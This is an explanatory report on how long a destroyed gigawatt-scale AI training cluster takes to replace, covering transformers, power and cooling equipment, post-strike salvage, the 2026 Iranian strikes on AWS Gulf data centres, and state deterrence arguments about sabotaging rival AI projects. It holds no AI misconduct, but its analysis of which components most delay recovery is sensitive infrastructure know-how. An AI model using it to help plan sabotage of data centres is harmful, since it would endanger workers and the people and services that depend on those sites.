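# How long it takes to replace a destroyed AI cluster: accelerators, transformers, power equipment and buildings

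## What an AI cluster is made of and why its recovery time matters

An AI training cluster is a group of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend line) that sit at one site and share a network so that they can all work on one training run. The biggest clusters occupy campuses that draw about as much electricity as the city of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI. If a fire, a flood or an attack destroys such a campus, its owner loses the model being trained along with the chips, buildings, transformers and cooling equipment. Engineers can reload a saved copy of the model on other machines within days, but replacement equipment has to be manufactured, and many of the factories that make it already have customers waiting.

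Recovery time, the interval between the loss of a cluster and the day the site can do its old work again, costs the owner money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a financial model of data centers to estimate that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US site more than $500 million over its life. Multiplying by ten gives a crude estimate of more than $5 billion for a gigawatt campus. Carnegie modelled a new site that opens late, whereas the owner of a destroyed site also has to pay for the equipment twice.

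One example will serve throughout: a single campus that draws 1 gigawatt and has its own high-voltage substation, here called the reference site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to IT hardware and $14 billion to everything else, from electrical and cooling equipment to labor and land. Server power is only what the computing equipment draws. The whole facility needs about 1.3 times as much, mostly for cooling, so 1 gigawatt at the meter supports roughly 770 megawatts of servers. At the same rates the reference site costs about $34 billion, some $23 billion of it IT hardware. (Epoch AI's own round figure per gigawatt of facility power is closer to $30 billion, and its estimate for OpenAI's Abilene campus, with 1.2 gigawatts planned, is $32 billion.)

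Computers account for two-thirds of the cost, but a part that makes up a small share of it can still delay the whole replacement. Tracing how electricity enters the cluster and how heat leaves it helps show which parts might do this.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Transmission lines deliver power at a voltage too high for buildings to use, so a large power transformer in the substation lowers it to medium voltage. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), written for an association of power engineers, describes a conventional design in which medium voltage is around 11 to 15 kilovolts. Transformers of this class often have ratings above 100 megavolt-amperes (treated here as megawatts), so the reference site needs several. They are the clearest example of a custom-built part in a cluster, because manufacturers design them to order for the buyer's voltages and site.

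The switchgear around the transformers consists of breakers and switches that route power, cut off faulty sections and protect the equipment behind them. Manufacturers sell switchgear in standard families, but at transmission voltages they largely build it to order too. Backup generators, typically diesel, connect on the medium-voltage side. They are catalogue models, but data centers use many of them. Epoch AI cites plans for one Anthropic data center with 238.

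A second, much smaller transformer then lowers the voltage to about 480 volts in the United States, or 400 in Europe and Asia. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the conventional route. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially batteries with converters on either side, supplies power during short interruptions. Distribution units carry the current through the building to the racks, the cabinets that hold the accelerators. Power supplies in each rack convert alternating current to direct current at 48 volts, and converters beside the chips reduce that to less than 1 volt.

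Almost all the equipment past the substation is standard and installed in many identical copies. Meier and colleagues describe large data centers as modular blocks that an owner can add as demand grows. One newer type of power supply handles 18 kilowatts, with six to a shelf. A buyer can therefore reorder such items from stock designs, perhaps from more than one supplier, and the site can restart block by block once the shared electricity supply is back.

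However, the designs are changing, which complicates any plan to buy the same equipment again. Lee and colleagues point out that a rack drawing 1 megawatt would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. Large operators are therefore moving to about 800 volts, and a site destroyed today might reopen with racks that its old power equipment could not supply. Some transitional designs accept existing server trays, which would help an owner who salvages them. Lee and colleagues also review solid-state transformers, which use power electronics in place of a heavy iron core. These connect at medium voltage, so they would replace the smaller transformer but not the large custom-built one, and they still need to become more reliable.

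### From the chip to the outside air

According to Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack of 72 accelerators is a little over 2 meters tall, covers about half a square meter of floor, and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Nearly all the electricity that enters the chips becomes heat. At 100 kilowatts a rack, the reference site would hold about 7,700 racks and 550,000 accelerators. The true numbers would be lower because racks use more than 100 kilowatts and other equipment also needs power.

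Air cannot carry this much heat out of such a small space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal "cold plates" fixed to the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. That water flows to chillers, which work like refrigerators. Some chillers transfer the heat to another water loop, which releases it through evaporation in a cooling tower. Others blow outside air across their coils, which uses far less water. The cold plates have to fit the chip. Chillers and towers are mostly standard machines, but the pipework that joins them is designed for a particular building.

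An ordinary data center rack uses around 10 kilowatts, a tenth of what an AI rack uses. So an owner who rescues the accelerators from a ruined building needs more than a hall with spare floor space. The hall must also have liquid cooling and enough power for each rack, and halls like that are usually full of other accelerators.

### Lead time, backlog and critical path

How soon a destroyed cluster can be replaced depends partly on the *lead time* for its parts, which is the time from placing an order to delivery. When demand is high, much of the lead time comes from the manufacturer's *backlog*, the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered. For example, if a factory has a backlog of 200 units and finishes 100 a year, a new customer waits two years for a turn unless allowed to skip the queue, even if the unit itself takes only a few months to make.

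The *critical path* is the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest finishing date. As an invented example, suppose the buildings take 18 months, the accelerators 10 and the transformers 30, and all three start at the same time. Commissioning, which means testing and switching on the installed equipment, then takes another 2 months, so the site reopens after 32 months. Getting the transformers six months sooner would cut this to 26 months, but getting the accelerators six months sooner would not change it, because they are not on the critical path.

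Some new data centers have already been finished but could not get a grid connection, according to *From Grid to Chip*, a 2026 review by Song, Kong and colleagues from Aalborg University in Denmark. The review says that building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. It also cites an International Energy Agency finding that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A recovery estimate should not use the 5 to 10 years directly, because much of that time goes on queues, studies and new lines, and a destroyed site may keep its place on the grid.

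Among the large US sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, though the low end is a company's own projection. This range can overstate the time needed to rebuild because it includes clearing land and laying roads, which a rebuilder can often skip. It can also understate it, because a developer can order the equipment with the longest delivery times well before construction starts, while a rebuilder has nothing on order after a sudden loss.

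### Why deterrence theorists care

Recovery time also matters strategically. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that no state can safely bid for AI dominance, because its rivals can sabotage the attempt with relative ease. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reduces the argument to three claims: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China therefore acts to stop it, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. The two countries' roles could be reversed.

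Even if sabotage is easy, this argument holds only if the damage lasts, because a state that can restore its cluster in a few weeks has little reason to give up. Delaney counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay US AI development by at least six months. He puts the three claims at about 70%, 60% and 60%, for a combined chance of roughly 25%. Those are one reviewer's personal estimates, but the six-month threshold is useful because it makes part of a dispute about statecraft depend on how long equipment takes to replace.

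In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether repeated sabotage is viable. Each side may strengthen its defenses and run out of ways to sabotage the other, in which case deterrence would fail in the long run. How soon a state must sabotage its rival again depends on how fast the rival rebuilds. Barnett and Scher also ask how long a country would take to build an AI data center or make its own AI chips. They count both as part of *breakout time*, the time a state would need to advance secretly past whatever level of AI its rivals tolerate. For a state that has just lost its clusters, rebuilding time is a large part of its breakout time.

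Governments have reason to want to know how long a destroyed AI cluster takes to replace. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that US policymakers rehearse the decision to block a Chinese project to build human-level AI, including when and how to do it. War has also already damaged data centers. Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

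### Lost training against lost equipment

The claim that replacement time dominates the setback can be put as an argument:

1. A recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume, survives away from the destroyed site.
2. With that copy, the run loses only the work done since the last save, which is hours or days.
3. The equipment has no such copy. Somebody has to make, deliver, install and test each replacement, which takes months or years.
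4. In the meantime, no other accelerators take over the work.
5. Therefore the setback, measured in months of the lost cluster's work, is almost exactly the replacement time.

Operators' spending supports the second premise. Meier and colleagues report that AI training centers typically do without an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for their computing equipment. If the power fails, the run restarts from its last checkpoint, and the progress a UPS would save is not worth the cost of the batteries.

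This practice is weaker evidence for the first premise, because a checkpoint made against power cuts can sit in the same building as the accelerators and would burn with them. Copying it to another site is a separate decision, and an easy one compared with a $34 billion rebuild, but someone has to make it before the fire.

A short calculation shows how much each premise matters. Let *w* be the work lost since the last surviving copy, *R* the replacement time, and *f* the share of the lost capacity that the owner can find elsewhere while waiting. Then

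setback = *w* + (1 − *f*) × *R*

in months of the lost cluster's work. Take a copy that is one day old, a replacement time of 18 months (the low end of Song and colleagues' range for construction) and no capacity elsewhere. The setback is 18 months and a day. Lost training makes up less than 0.2% of it.

If no copy survived and the run was three months old, the setback would rise to 21 months, but lost training would still account for only a seventh of it. The conclusion therefore still holds without its first premise, at least while replacement is slow. It looks weaker if rebuilding is fast. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster, which was far smaller than the reference site, in 122 days. If the reference site could also be rebuilt in four months, losing a three-month run would account for nearly half of a seven-month setback. An owner who lost every copy of its earlier models,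 data and code, as well as the current run, might lose years of work, so *w* could exceed *R*.

The formula also assumes that the staff survive, including those who know how to resume the run. Rebuilding the site would require construction workers too. About 3,000 workers were at Abilene in July 2025, and a rebuild would compete with every other data center under construction for the same trades. If the people needed are gone or busy, *R* increases by an amount that suppliers' lead times don't include.

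Only *f* can overturn the result. If the owner finds half the lost capacity elsewhere, an 18-month setback falls to 9 months. If it finds all of it, the setback is a day plus the time needed to move. Other accelerators do exist. In late 2025, the 13 large US sites in Epoch AI's data together held only about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide (one H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100). Because work can move to other accelerators, losing 18 months of one cluster's work need not delay an AI milestone by 18 months. The delay to a whole country depends on its other clusters and on how fast it adds more.

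It is harder to tell whether any of those accelerators are free. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) said that the Pentagon and other US national security agencies have little slack to replace lost data center capacity, particularly in wartime. An AI company may have more options, because even if all its accelerators are busy, some may be serving customers rather than training models, and the company could free those by turning customers away.

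## Finding out what can be repaired after a strike

The owner of a damaged cluster must know what survived to order the right parts. At the reference site, that means inspecting about 7,700 racks and the substation, cooling plant and buildings that serve them. The results can greatly change the replacement time. For example, if the large power transformers pass their tests, the owner avoids what may be the longest wait in the schedule.

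### The first weeks on site

Engineers rarely get into the site on the first day. Fire crews control it while anything is burning, and explosives specialists have to search for unexploded munitions. Fire crews also cut the electricity, often including the backup generators, and the owner needs permission to turn it back on. Batteries stay charged with the power off, and damaged lithium-ion cells can reignite days after a fire seems to be out. Technicians have to disconnect and remove them before anyone else can work nearby.

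Structural engineers then decide which parts of the buildings people may enter and which parts can carry equipment. Heat can weaken steel and concrete that still look sound. A fully equipped AI rack weighs more than a ton, so a floor that is safe to walk on may not be safe for moving racks. Workers sometimes have to prop up a roof before removing the undamaged machines beneath it.

Electrical testing starts at the substation and moves inward, with the power off. For a large transformer, engineers check the oil for gases produced by overheating or arcing. They also test the insulation and send signals of many frequencies through the windings. If the response differs from the factory record, the windings may have moved. If equipment was soaked, larger switchgear can often be dried, cleaned, retested and reused, but small sealed breakers and UPS electronics usually need replacing. When a section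 passes, electricians switch it on by itself and monitor it before connecting the next.

Smoke can ruin accelerators that the fire never reached. Burning cable insulation often gives off hydrogen chloride, which combines with moisture to form an acid that corrodes metal contacts. The corrosion continues after the fire is out, so salvage crews dry the air and start cleaning within days, before they know which machines are worth saving. Water does the most harm to boards that are switched on when they get wet, and technicians can often dry and clean the others. Shock damage is harder to detect. A cracked solder joint may pass a quick test and then fail once the chip heats up, so each machine needs a long test under full load.

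That last test needs full power and liquid cooling, which a ruined site cannot provide, so the owner must first repair part of the site or ship the racks to a hall that has both. The number of test positions then limits how fast racks can be tested. To use invented rates, testing every rack from the reference site would take 154 days at 50 racks a day, or 39 days at 200.

Inspectors sort equipment into reusable, repairable and lost. Accelerators in doubtful condition are difficult to classify because a large training run uses thousands of chips in step, and one failure can halt the run until engineers restart it from a checkpoint. An owner might therefore use suspect machines to serve customers, where a failure interrupts less work, and strip the worst ones for parts. Recovering 30% of the IT hardware would save the reference site's owner about $7 billion. It would bring the reopening forward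 only if accelerators were on the critical path, although the recovered machines could start work earlier in another hall.

The owner can order replacements for parts with long lead times on the first day, without waiting for the sorting to finish. If an old part turns out to work, the owner can cancel its replacement or keep it as a spare.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's strikes of March 2026 show part of this process in wartime. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other but far enough apart that a local accident should stop only one of them.

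On the afternoon of March 1, local time, objects struck an AWS data center in one UAE zone and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the building's power and its generators, and hours later AWS was still waiting for permission to restore them, according to AWS notices copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). A second UAE zone failed overnight. In Bahrain, a drone came down near another facility and damaged it. AWS then confirmed that drones had hit two UAE sites directly. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

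AWS's public expectations for recovery in the UAE changed as follows. Times in early March are in UTC. *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) covered the April notice, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) covered the September notice.

| Date in 2026 | Time since the first strike | What AWS expected |
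|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 5 hours | Several hours to restore connectivity |
| March 2 | 26 hours | At least a day |
| March 3 | 36 hours | A "prolonged" recovery |
| April 30 | 60 days | Several months to restore normal operations |
| September 15 | 198 days | No date; data held only in one zone is beyond recovery |

Bahrain fared worse, and the sources disagree about when it lost a second zone. Markovic dates the loss to April, but customers' logs point to late March. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) has an entry about it on March 24, and by April 1 the database company MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) was describing the company's Bahrain workloads as not operational. Both dates may be partly right, since the Financial Times reported new strike damage to Amazon's Bahrain operation at the start of April, according to Yahoo! Finance's *Amazon's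 cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*.

In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) reports that AWS had already moved its operations off the site in early April. We therefore cannot use the site to measure how long the damage from a single strike lasts.

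On September 15 AWS gave up on data and resources held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that burned on March 1. Work continues on the other two UAE zones, one of which had been running normally in early March. AWS said it would give updates on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that repairs were under way but had no completion date.

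Recovery times from outage trackers can be misleading in this case. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) lists the Bahrain outage as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, although customers there still had no service. MongoDB marked its own entry resolved on September 3 to tidy its status page, but wrote in that entry that the problem was ongoing.

### Why early estimates tend to be too short

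AWS's first estimate covered the work it knew about, which was getting permission to turn the power back on and reconnecting the zone. A day later, AWS listed repairs to the facilities, cooling and power systems, coordination with local authorities, and safety checks for its staff. Cooling can't be tested properly without power, and servers can't be load-tested without cooling, so some faults can be found only after others are repaired. An early estimate that includes only known faults is therefore accurate only if everything still untested works.

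An estimate of repair time that assumes inspectors will find no more faults is usually too short. Suppose ten systems await inspection and each has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would delay reopening. If the faults are independent, the chance of finding none is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the estimate would be too short about 89% of the time. Faults from the same fire tend to occur together, which raises the chance of finding none above 11% but also means that when there are faults, there tend to be more of them.

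The wording of an estimate can also mislead. Five hours after warning of a prolonged recovery, AWS repeated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day. The two statements are compatible because a building can have power long before its customers have normal service. The estimate was true as a minimum, but readers who took it as a forecast would have been wrong by months.

Further attacks can also make a reasonable repair estimate wrong. Amazon's sites were hit repeatedly, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* noted that starting repairs during an uneasy truce was risky. A more useful estimate would give a range, list the systems nobody has tested yet, and show how much time each would add if it failed.

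### Restoring data, restoring service and rebuilding

A site can lose its old data for good and later reopen with new machines. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that it could not restore access to the data and resources hosted only in the affected places. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS also said it was replacing the damaged UAE infrastructure. Some September headlines, including the one in Arab News, went further than AWS's statement and suggested that the company had abandoned its buildings.

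Some service came back before the buildings did. AWS changed its software so that the UAE region could work around the missing zones, and by March 3 customers could save new files there and read them back. Full access to files from before the strikes still depended on the damaged equipment. Most customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. MongoDB told customers whose databases already spanned several regions to expect little or no impact.

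Customers in Bahrain had about four weeks at most to get their data out. On March 3, with one zone down, AWS urged them to copy it to another region. By April 1, MongoDB had no recovery option for data held only in Bahrain, and customers who had waited for the repair lost what they had left there. In the UAE, the tools for moving data were damaged too. According to updates relayed in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), AWS acknowledged in early March that its backup services were impaired. It suspended the automatic deletion of old backups to preserve what remained.

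If a checkpoint survives in a damaged hall, the training cluster's owner should therefore copy it out before repairing the hall. A copy in the next building may not be enough. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of any one zone, but the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three, so standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The damage in Bahrain also exceeded what AWS had designed its services there to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

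### How far a cloud site resembles a training cluster

The access delays, water damage and growing estimates should carry over to an AI campus, because they come from buildings, fire crews and the order of repairs. They depend little on what the computers were doing.

The length of the outage is a less reliable guide to how long an AI cluster would take to repair. AWS has not published a list of what it lost and doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is waiting for transformers, servers or a lasting ceasefire before restoring a zone. Amazon also had less reason to hurry once most customers had left. A company whose only large cluster was down would probably push harder and pay more to get it back.

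The equipment in an AI cluster, however, could slow recovery. Liquid cooling adds pipes, pumps and cold plates that inspectors must check for leaks and contamination. Accelerators are also harder to replace than ordinary servers, which justifies slower, more careful salvage. A cloud region can reopen a few machines at a time because each is useful on its own, whereas a partly restored cluster can train only if enough accelerators share a working network, and the run will progress more slowly.

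Permanent data loss should be less common for training clusters than it was in the Gulf. A cloud region holds files for many separate customers, some of whom will have no copy elsewhere. An AI company can set one backup policy for all its checkpoints and check that its staff follow it.

### The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

Accidental data center fires provide examples of recovery in peacetime. On March 10, 2021, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed SBG2, one of four data centers that the French hosting company OVHcloud ran there, and burned part of its neighbor, SBG1. OVHcloud at first planned to restart SBG1 and the undamaged SBG4 on March 15, and SBG3, also undamaged, on March 19. Those dates slipped, and on March 19 batteries in SBG1 began to smoke. The company gave up on restarting that building and moved its usable servers to other sites. Service in the intact buildings returned in stages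 from the second half of March into April. Some customers lost data permanently because their backups were at the same site.

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computer systems for the government. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at its data center in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and the shutdown took hundreds more offline. The final count of affected systems was 709. Officials expected to need about four weeks to set up the destroyed systems again at a center in Daegu. More than half of the 709 were working after four weeks, but restoring all of them took until the end of December, about three months after the fire. A government file store also lost 858 terabytes of data that had no outside backup.

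The OVHcloud and Korean government recoveries both took longer than first estimated, although no attack disrupted the work. This suggests the war was not the only reason AWS's estimates were too short. These cases are well known partly because they went badly, so they can't show how often early estimates fail. They are also a poor guide to how long rebuilding takes, because both organizations restored service largely by using undamaged rooms and other sites. Their recovery times of a few weeks and three months mostly reflect how fast they could move and reconnect systems. The owner of the reference site could recover as quickly only if they had another hall fit for AI racks.

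### An estimate for an AI data center

Direct estimates for AI sites are scarce. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the security firm Gladstone AI based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, quotes a data center security lead who guessed that an attacked site would be out of action for at least six months and perhaps a year. This is one person's guess, with no breakdown by part. The UAE zone that burned on March 1 still had no return date six and a half months later. That fits the guess but does little to confirm it, because the war continued and the zone was not built for AI training. If the guess is about right, even its low end reaches the six-month delay that Delaney says deterrence requires, provided the owner cannot move the work elsewhere.

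## Replacing high-voltage transformers

If tests show that the reference site's large power transformers are beyond repair, the owner has to order new ones. US buyers typically wait two to three years for a large transformer. Most of that time probably passes before the factory starts work, so an owner with enough money or government help may get one much sooner.

### From drawings to a working transformer

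A transformer has two sets of copper coils, or windings, around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the other. The ratio of turns in the two windings sets the ratio of their voltages, so a transformer that lowers 230 kilovolts to 11.5 kilovolts has 20 times as many turns in its high-voltage winding as in its low-voltage winding.

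Engineers design each large unit to order, and it must withstand the surge of current that a fault on the buyer's local grid could send through it. The buyer then checks the drawings. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026), gives an average of about 1.3 large transformers per design. Factories have little reason to stock finished units because so few would suit the next buyer.

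The core is made of thin sheets of *grain-oriented electrical steel*, whose crystals line up in one direction so that it magnetizes easily and wastes little energy as heat. Workers cut and stack thousands of these sheets. Skilled staff wind the copper by hand, according to S&P Global, because each design needs a different coil and a small flaw in the insulation can destroy the unit at high voltage.

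The paper that insulates a transformer's copper windings weakens when it absorbs moisture from the air. To dry it, the factory heats the assembled core and windings under vacuum for days, then seals them in a steel tank and fills the tank with oil. The oil insulates the windings and carries away their heat. Extra shifts can speed up the winding much more than the drying.

Before delivery, engineers run the transformer hot and apply voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails a test, workers have to open the tank and take the windings apart, which can delay delivery by months.

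Before shipping, crews drain the oil and remove the radiators and bushings (the insulated terminals that connect to the power lines). Even then, the largest units weigh about 400 tons, according to Pereira. They travel on heavy-lift ships, special rail cars and slow road transporters, and they need permits and route surveys. Transport is easier to arrange for a rebuilder, because the original transformers have already made the trip. At the site, crews refit the parts, refill the oil under vacuum and repeat many of the tests, which usually takes several weeks.

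### Time in the factory and time in the queue

Manufacturers rarely publish how long it takes to engineer, build and deliver a transformer, excluding the backlog of orders. One exception is Siemens Government Technologies' *Response to Request for Information (RFI)* (2015), written when the Department of Energy was considering a national transformer reserve. It estimates one to four months for engineering, two to five for manufacture and one to three for delivery, for a total of 4 to 12 months. The company quoted 8 to 20 months with the backlog included.

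The average wait is now about 29 months. If the work still takes 4 to 12 months, the queue accounts for 17 to 25 months, or roughly 60% to 85% of the total. The estimate is crude because it compares one manufacturer's figures from 2015 with a market average from 2025. Shortages of steel, copper wire or bushings may have lengthened the work since then, and moving up the queue would not remove those delays.

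Before the pandemic, when transformers were not yet in shortage, lead times for large ones were 30 to 60 weeks (7 to 14 months), according to an earlier Power Magazine article. Those times included some queueing, so an order that went straight to the front of the queue today would probably take between several months and a year.

The owner of a destroyed site can also save some of the engineering time by ordering the old design again. Siemens Government Technologies recommended using existing designs, reserving factory slots in advance and keeping critical materials on hand. If reusing the design eliminated the engineering stage entirely, manufacture and delivery would still take 3 to 8 months, based on the company's figures.

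### Current lead times

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports the most recent survey averages, for the second quarter of 2025. It gives separate averages for power transformers and for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage. The reference site takes its power from the grid, so it needs step-down transformers. A campus with its own power plant might need both kinds.

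Chopra and Boucher, two of the firm's analysts, gave earlier averages and a range in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, an article on its website. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, reported ranges in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). The newest figure in the table comes from Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026), which quotes an executive at the consulting firm PwC.

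| Date of figure | Source | What it measures | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Chopra and Boucher | Average | About 50 weeks (12 months) |
| 2024 | Chopra and Boucher | Average | 120 weeks (28 months) |
| 2024 | Chopra and Boucher | Range for large units | 80 to 210 weeks (18 to 48 months) |
| June 2024 | NIAC | Range for US buyers | 2 to 4 years |
| June 2024 | NIAC | One US factory | 5 years |
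| April–June 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | Average, power transformers | 128 weeks (29 months) |
| April–June 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | Average, generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks (33 months) |
| May 2026 | Reuters | PwC, some high-capacity units | Up to 4 years |

(Some articles give the step-up figure as 144 weeks.) In mid-2025, the average wait for power transformers was 10 weeks shorter than in the previous quarter, but one quarter's change is weak evidence of a trend. The 2026 figure is one executive's statement about the longest queues, so we can't tell from it whether the average has changed since.

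### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates are averages and others are maximums. PwC's four years is 208 weeks, almost exactly the top of the range that Chopra and Boucher gave for 2024, when the average was 120 weeks. The figures of "128 weeks" in 2025 and "up to four years" in 2026 could therefore both describe a market that had hardly changed.

Wood Mackenzie sorts transformers by type rather than by voltage, so its average lead time covers both modest substation units and the largest ones on the grid. A site that connects at 500 kilovolts should expect a longer wait than the average, because fewer factories can build and test equipment for that voltage.

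The wait also depends on the buyer. Utilities and large developers often have long-term agreements with manufacturers, and Reuters reports that some developers buy production slots well in advance, sometimes without a specific project. A newcomer gets whatever slots remain. The owner of the reference site may be more like an established customer, because a company that builds gigawatt campuses probably has transformers on order for the next one. It could send those to the damaged site if the voltages matched, but this would delay the new campus.

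Sources also measure lead times from different starting points. Wood Mackenzie counts from the day the manufacturer receives the order. In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, Patrick Tarver, a broker, says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the first drawings. He argues that there is no real shortage and that utilities wait so long because they only buy from familiar manufacturers. Tarver has a financial interest in this claim because he earns a commission on each sale, and the magazine could not confirm it, but it is plausible for some buyers. An owner in an emergency should ask smaller and foreign manufacturers for quotes, though a unit from an unfamiliar factory may need extra checks before the grid operator accepts it.

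News coverage in November 2026 reported that transformer lead times had quadrupled in about four years, to more than two years. This widely repeated figure may refer to *distribution* transformers, the smaller units that serve neighborhoods and buildings. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives a nearly identical figure for those, two years and a fourfold increase. For large transformers, the survey averages rose by a factor of about two and a half, from about 50 weeks to 128.

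### Why transformers are scarce

US demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation power transformers by 116%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by Reuters. Data centers are only part of the reason, since new power plants, factories and the replacement of old grid equipment also add to demand. Utilities already named lead times, factory capacity and shortages of labor and materials as their most pressing problem in the US Government Accountability Office's *Electricity Grid* (2023).

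Manufacturers were slow to respond. They had cut capacity during an earlier period of weak demand, according to S&P Global. Chopra and Boucher add that a manufacturer can take decades to recover its investment, and that full order books and higher margins give existing firms less reason to take the risk.

The United States also imports about 80% of its power transformers, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. A wartime rebuild would therefore depend on foreign factories, the governments that regulate them and open shipping routes.

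Only one US mill makes the grain-oriented steel that the cores need, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). US transformer factories can also import finished cores. Wood Mackenzie found that tariffs had pushed them to do so, because in 2025 the US charged a 50% duty on imported steel but none on qualifying cores from Canada and Mexico. Importing cores makes the factories less dependent on the mill but more dependent on trade with Canada and Mexico.

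### New factories and their opening dates

Several new US plants should ease the shortage, but only some will increase the supply of the largest transformers. Siemens Energy is building its first US factory for large power transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Reuters says it will open in 2026, while Power Magazine expects production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy's $457 million plant in South Boston, Virginia, should open in 2028 and become the country's largest maker of these transformers.

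In September 2026 Hitachi announced another plant, in Mississippi. It will make transformers rated at 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes and up to 230 kilovolts (Walton 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). The reference site would need at least seven of the largest, and could not use them if it connected at a higher voltage. The plant should start production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*).

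A new factory also needs time to train winders and reach full output. Michael Novev of the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that current expansions are unlikely to fully close the US supply gap within five years. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the shortage of generator step-up transformers will shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030, partly because weaker government support for renewable energy will reduce demand. If this forecast is right, the owner of a site destroyed in 2030 would face a shorter queue for these transformers than if it were destroyed today.

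### The Johns Hopkins forecast

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, tries to estimate how far US supply will fall short. It covers the equipment that connects and converts electricity, from transformers to the inverters on solar farms. Factories keep their output figures private, so Yao and Dvorkin estimate supply from the metals available to make the equipment.

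They start with demand. Each year the country needs equipment for new power plants and loads, plus replacements for old units that fail. To estimate the failures, they use a standard formula for the chance that a unit has failed by age *t*:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*t*/*α*)^*β*]

For transformers, the model's main case sets *α* at 49.6 years and *β* at 4.6, so about 31% of units fail by age 40. The model converts the required capacity into tons of steel, copper and other metals, then uses trade and production data to calculate the share of each metal that US equipment makers could obtain. If there isn't enough metal for everything, the model allocates it proportionally as far as possible, then prioritizes grid transformers, followed by generating equipment, and finally data centers and other users.

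In the model, fast growth in electricity demand leaves the country 14.5% short of transformers in 2030. The shortage rises to 25% if less predictable trading partners cut their supplies of materials by 70%. Copper becomes the limiting metal in 2027. With moderate growth, the supply of grid transformers meets demand through 2030, but there is a 40% shortage of the smaller transformers used inside data centers.

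Dvorkin described the outlook more strongly to Newsweek, saying that transformer shortages are likely by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth in demand (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). In the study's moderate scenario, shortages are likely by then for data center transformers but not for the large grid units that the reference site needs.

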